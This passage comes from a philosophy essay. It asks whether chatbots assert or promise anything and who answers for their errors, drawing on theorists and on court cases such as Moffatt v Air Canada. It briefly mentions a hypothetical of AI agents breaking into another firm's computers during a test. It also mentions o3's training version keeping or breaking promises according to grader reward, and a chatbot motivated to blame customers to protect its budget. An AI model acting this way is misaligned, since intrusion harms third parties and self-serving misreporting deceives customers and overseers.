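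As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, a sanction has three conditions. Listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and post-training makes some models sensitive to people's assessments. To show that meeting the first two conditions isn't enough, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself, but nobody would say that pressing the button punishes it.

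In the cousin's case, customers can report the wrong answer and the shop can have the chatbot corrected, but none of this is bad for the chatbot. Butlin and Viebahn therefore conclude that a chatbot like this one doesn't assert anything. They suggest that it would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, before losing credibility could be bad for it.

Butlin and Viebahn's account doesn't explain exactly what it takes to have interests, which makes it hard to apply to a borderline system. It also has trouble with people who have nothing left to lose. A dying man who tells his daughter where he hid his will has made an assertion, even if he will be dead before she looks. They can reply that he is still the kind of being that others can sanction, even though nobody will get the chance. But then his words are an assertion because of a general fact about him, and it isn't obvious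 why that fact should matter so much when his daughter only cares whether he is right about the will.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) raises a related doubt about settling the matter by defining assertion. Even if assertion requires attitudes that models lack, we could call their statements "quasi-assertions", and listeners may learn from them just as they learn from assertions. Passengers learn the gate number from an airport loudspeaker whether a person or a computer makes the announcement. The philosopher Neri Marsili argues that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people's intuitions conflict. Even if the cousin accepts this, he may still want to know who will deal with his complaint.

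### Promises that the company didn't make

Guido Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that the company can't always answer for what its model says. Philosophers already speak of a *responsibility gap* when a learning machine causes harm that nobody could control or predict. Löhr thinks speech leads to a special kind of gap because it creates obligations to particular people. A drunk driver may have to answer to the whole community, but someone who promises to mow a neighbour's lawn owes it to that neighbour.

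Löhr accepts that companies sometimes speak through chatbots. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. A shop is also responsible for its refund policy, so he could agree that the shop should answer to the cousin. But suppose the chatbot had added, "I'll remind you a week before the deadline," and no reminder came.

Löhr's examples involve an imaginary Alexa 2.0, which adapts to its owner over about a year. Its owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Another time, it promises to buy a new product as soon as it is available, and doesn't. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong, and Amazon had warned in the manual that Alexa would make mistakes while it was learning. Löhr argues that Amazon would be responsible for a defective product or for racist remarks, but not for each particular promise, which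 the company could neither control nor foresee.

Löhr argues that we can hardly make sense of a promise unless someone is bound by it. If no human being or company is bound by Alexa's promise, then either Alexa hasn't really promised anything, and we have no proper words for what it does, or we have to widen our notion of responsibility so that Alexa itself can have some. He prefers to widen the notion.

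The argument relies too heavily on control. A shop can't predict everything a new clerk will say, but it can't disown her promises on the grounds that she is still learning. Löhr could reply that the clerk, unlike Alexa, also answers to the customer personally. He would be right, but the gap would be narrower than he suggests, because the company could still owe the customer an explanation and a remedy.

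Denying that Alexa speaks also has fewer drawbacks than Löhr thinks. People say that a clock "says" ten past four without supposing it has made a commitment. They could also say that the chatbot displayed the wrong refund period. Widening the notion of responsibility, however, would help the cousin only if it gave him someone who could explain the mistake or put it right. If it only let the shop send his complaint to the chatbot, he would be worse off.

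Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that machines don't assert anything. Like Brandom, they treat an assertion as an action for which the speaker is responsible, and they argue that machines can't be responsible for their actions. To hold something responsible, they say, we must be able to conceive of it feeling remorse, and to tell its remorse from irritation at being caught. With people, we tell the difference partly from their faces and tone of voice. Sparrow and Flenady ask what it would mean for something that looked like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. They add that their conclusion doesn't depend on this explanation, only on the claim that machines can't be responsible.

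They conclude that a machine's statements give us reason to believe something only where people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong, since the rings of a felled tree can give us reason to believe it was eighty years old, though nobody is responsible for them. If the shop's chatbot gave the right refund period 99 times in 100, its answer would also be fairly good evidence, even if the shop didn't stand behind it. Without the shop's backing, though, the cousin would have nobody to turn to if the answer was wrong.

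### How courts have assigned responsibility

In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided a case much like the cousin's. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its actual policy didn't allow applications after the journey.

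To avoid paying, Air Canada made an argument that, in the tribunal's view, amounted to saying the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its information was accurate. It could have found the same if the error had been a typo on a web page. Its decision therefore doesn't imply that the chatbot asserted anything, or even that the airline asserted something through it.

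Later courts reached different results in different kinds of case.

| Court | What the system produced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A state court in Georgia, US, May 2025 | ChatGPT told a journalist that someone had accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, which was false | The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because its warnings meant that a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the output as fact |
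| A regional court in Hamburg, September 2025 | xAI's chatbot Grok posted a false claim about how the campaign group Campact gets its money | The court treated the claim as xAI's own and issued an interim order against repeating it |
| The Hangzhou Internet Court in China, in a decision made public in January 2026 | A chatbot gave a user false information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong | The court dismissed his claim against the company and held that the promise bound neither the chatbot nor the company |

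The Hangzhou case comes closest to the gap that Löhr describes, because the user was given the words of a promise that bound nobody. But the court could still deal with the complaint without finding anyone who had made the promise. It considered whether the company had been careless and decided that it hadn't. The Georgia decision fits Mallory's theory better, since it depended partly on how a reasonable reader would take the output. A shop would find it harder to rely on warnings if it offered a chatbot specifically to tell customers about its own policy.

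A mother sued the companion service Character.AI over her son's death, and the company argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covered its chatbots' output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to rule, at that early stage of the case, that the output was speech. Even a final ruling wouldn't have shown whether a chatbot can make a promise, because it would have been about constitutional protection, which can cover what listeners receive as well as what speakers say.

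Companies may have to answer for what their AI agents do as well as for what their chatbots say. Suppose a company's agents broke into another firm's computers during a test. If the other firm could prove that the company should have foreseen the attack and had taken too few precautions, it might win a lawsuit without showing that the agents were to blame, much as someone can sue the owner of a dangerous dog without blaming the dog.

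Courts can decide who has to pay, or stop doing something, under a particular law without deciding whether a machine means what it says. Their decisions still matter to the philosophical question, because law and convention help determine what counts as a company's statement. A company can make a promise only because people count certain acts of its employees as its promises. If courts regularly treated what a shop's chatbot says about refunds as the shop's own statements, the shop really would be making statements through the chatbot, as Nickel expected.

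A court couldn't make the chatbot itself answerable in the same way. Legislators could register the chatbot as a legal person and give it a fund to pay claims. The cousin could then sue it and perhaps recover his £200. But a company can answer for its promises partly because its staff can read a complaint and consider whether it is fair. Registering the chatbot wouldn't give it that ability, though the chatbot might already have it.

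### Whether memory, identity and consequences would be enough

Like the family's assistant, the shop's chatbot could keep a record of its answers and use it to correct mistakes. Such a record would be very useful, but it wouldn't show that the chatbot was answering for what it had said earlier. Call centres keep similar records so that one clerk can answer for another's mistake. The clerk who opens the file apologises on the company's behalf, even though she wasn't there when the mistake was made.

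A stable identity would seem to help, but it isn't clear what has to stay the same in a chatbot. Mallory points out that Siri stayed the same character while Apple changed the software behind it. If the shop replaced its chatbot's model in March but kept the name and the records, customers could still complain to the same chatbot about February's answers. But retraining the new model for what the old one said would be like training a new clerk because her predecessor was rude. If only the name and the records continue, the shop has a steady point of contact, but that isn't quite the same as a speaker who can be blamed.

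Consequences are also easy to arrange. Suppose the chatbot answers 10,000 questions about refunds a month and gets one in 200 wrong, and each mistake costs the shop £80. The monthly cost is

10,000 × 1/200 × £80 = £4,000.

The shop could take this out of a budget that the chatbot needs to keep running. That would give the shop's managers a good reason to improve the chatbot, but it wouldn't by itself make the loss bad for the chatbot, just as paying for the self-cleaning thermometer's repairs wouldn't make the repairs bad for the thermometer.

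Some models do respond to what their graders reward, as the late training version of OpenAI's o3 did when it kept or broke its promise. This meets Butlin and Viebahn's condition of sensitivity, but it doesn't show that reward matters to the model, because a system can pursue something without being any better off for getting it. Even if a loss did matter to the model, that wouldn't be enough to make it answerable. A dog may dread a scolding, but it isn't answerable for eating the dinner, because it can't explain why it did so or offer to replace it.

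Feelings are probably not necessary for being answerable, since a company has to keep its promises even though only the people in it can feel ashamed. Feelings matter more to some ways of making amends. Green and Michel think a sincere apology requires regret, so a machine that feels nothing can't sincerely apologise. It could still correct its answer, warn other customers and arrange the refund. The cousin might be satisfied with that, as people often are when a company corrects a mistake without anyone sounding very sorry.

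Someone who is answerable can also reject an unfair complaint. If the cousin had misread "30" as "60", a clerk could tell him so and show him the message. A chatbot with a record could do the same, but its reply would be hard to trust if every refund came out of its budget, because it would have a motive to blame the customer. A clerk would have the same motive if the shop took each refund from her wages. If the chatbot told the cousin about its own mistake before he noticed, even though the refund would count against it, that would be a better sign that it was answering for what it had said.
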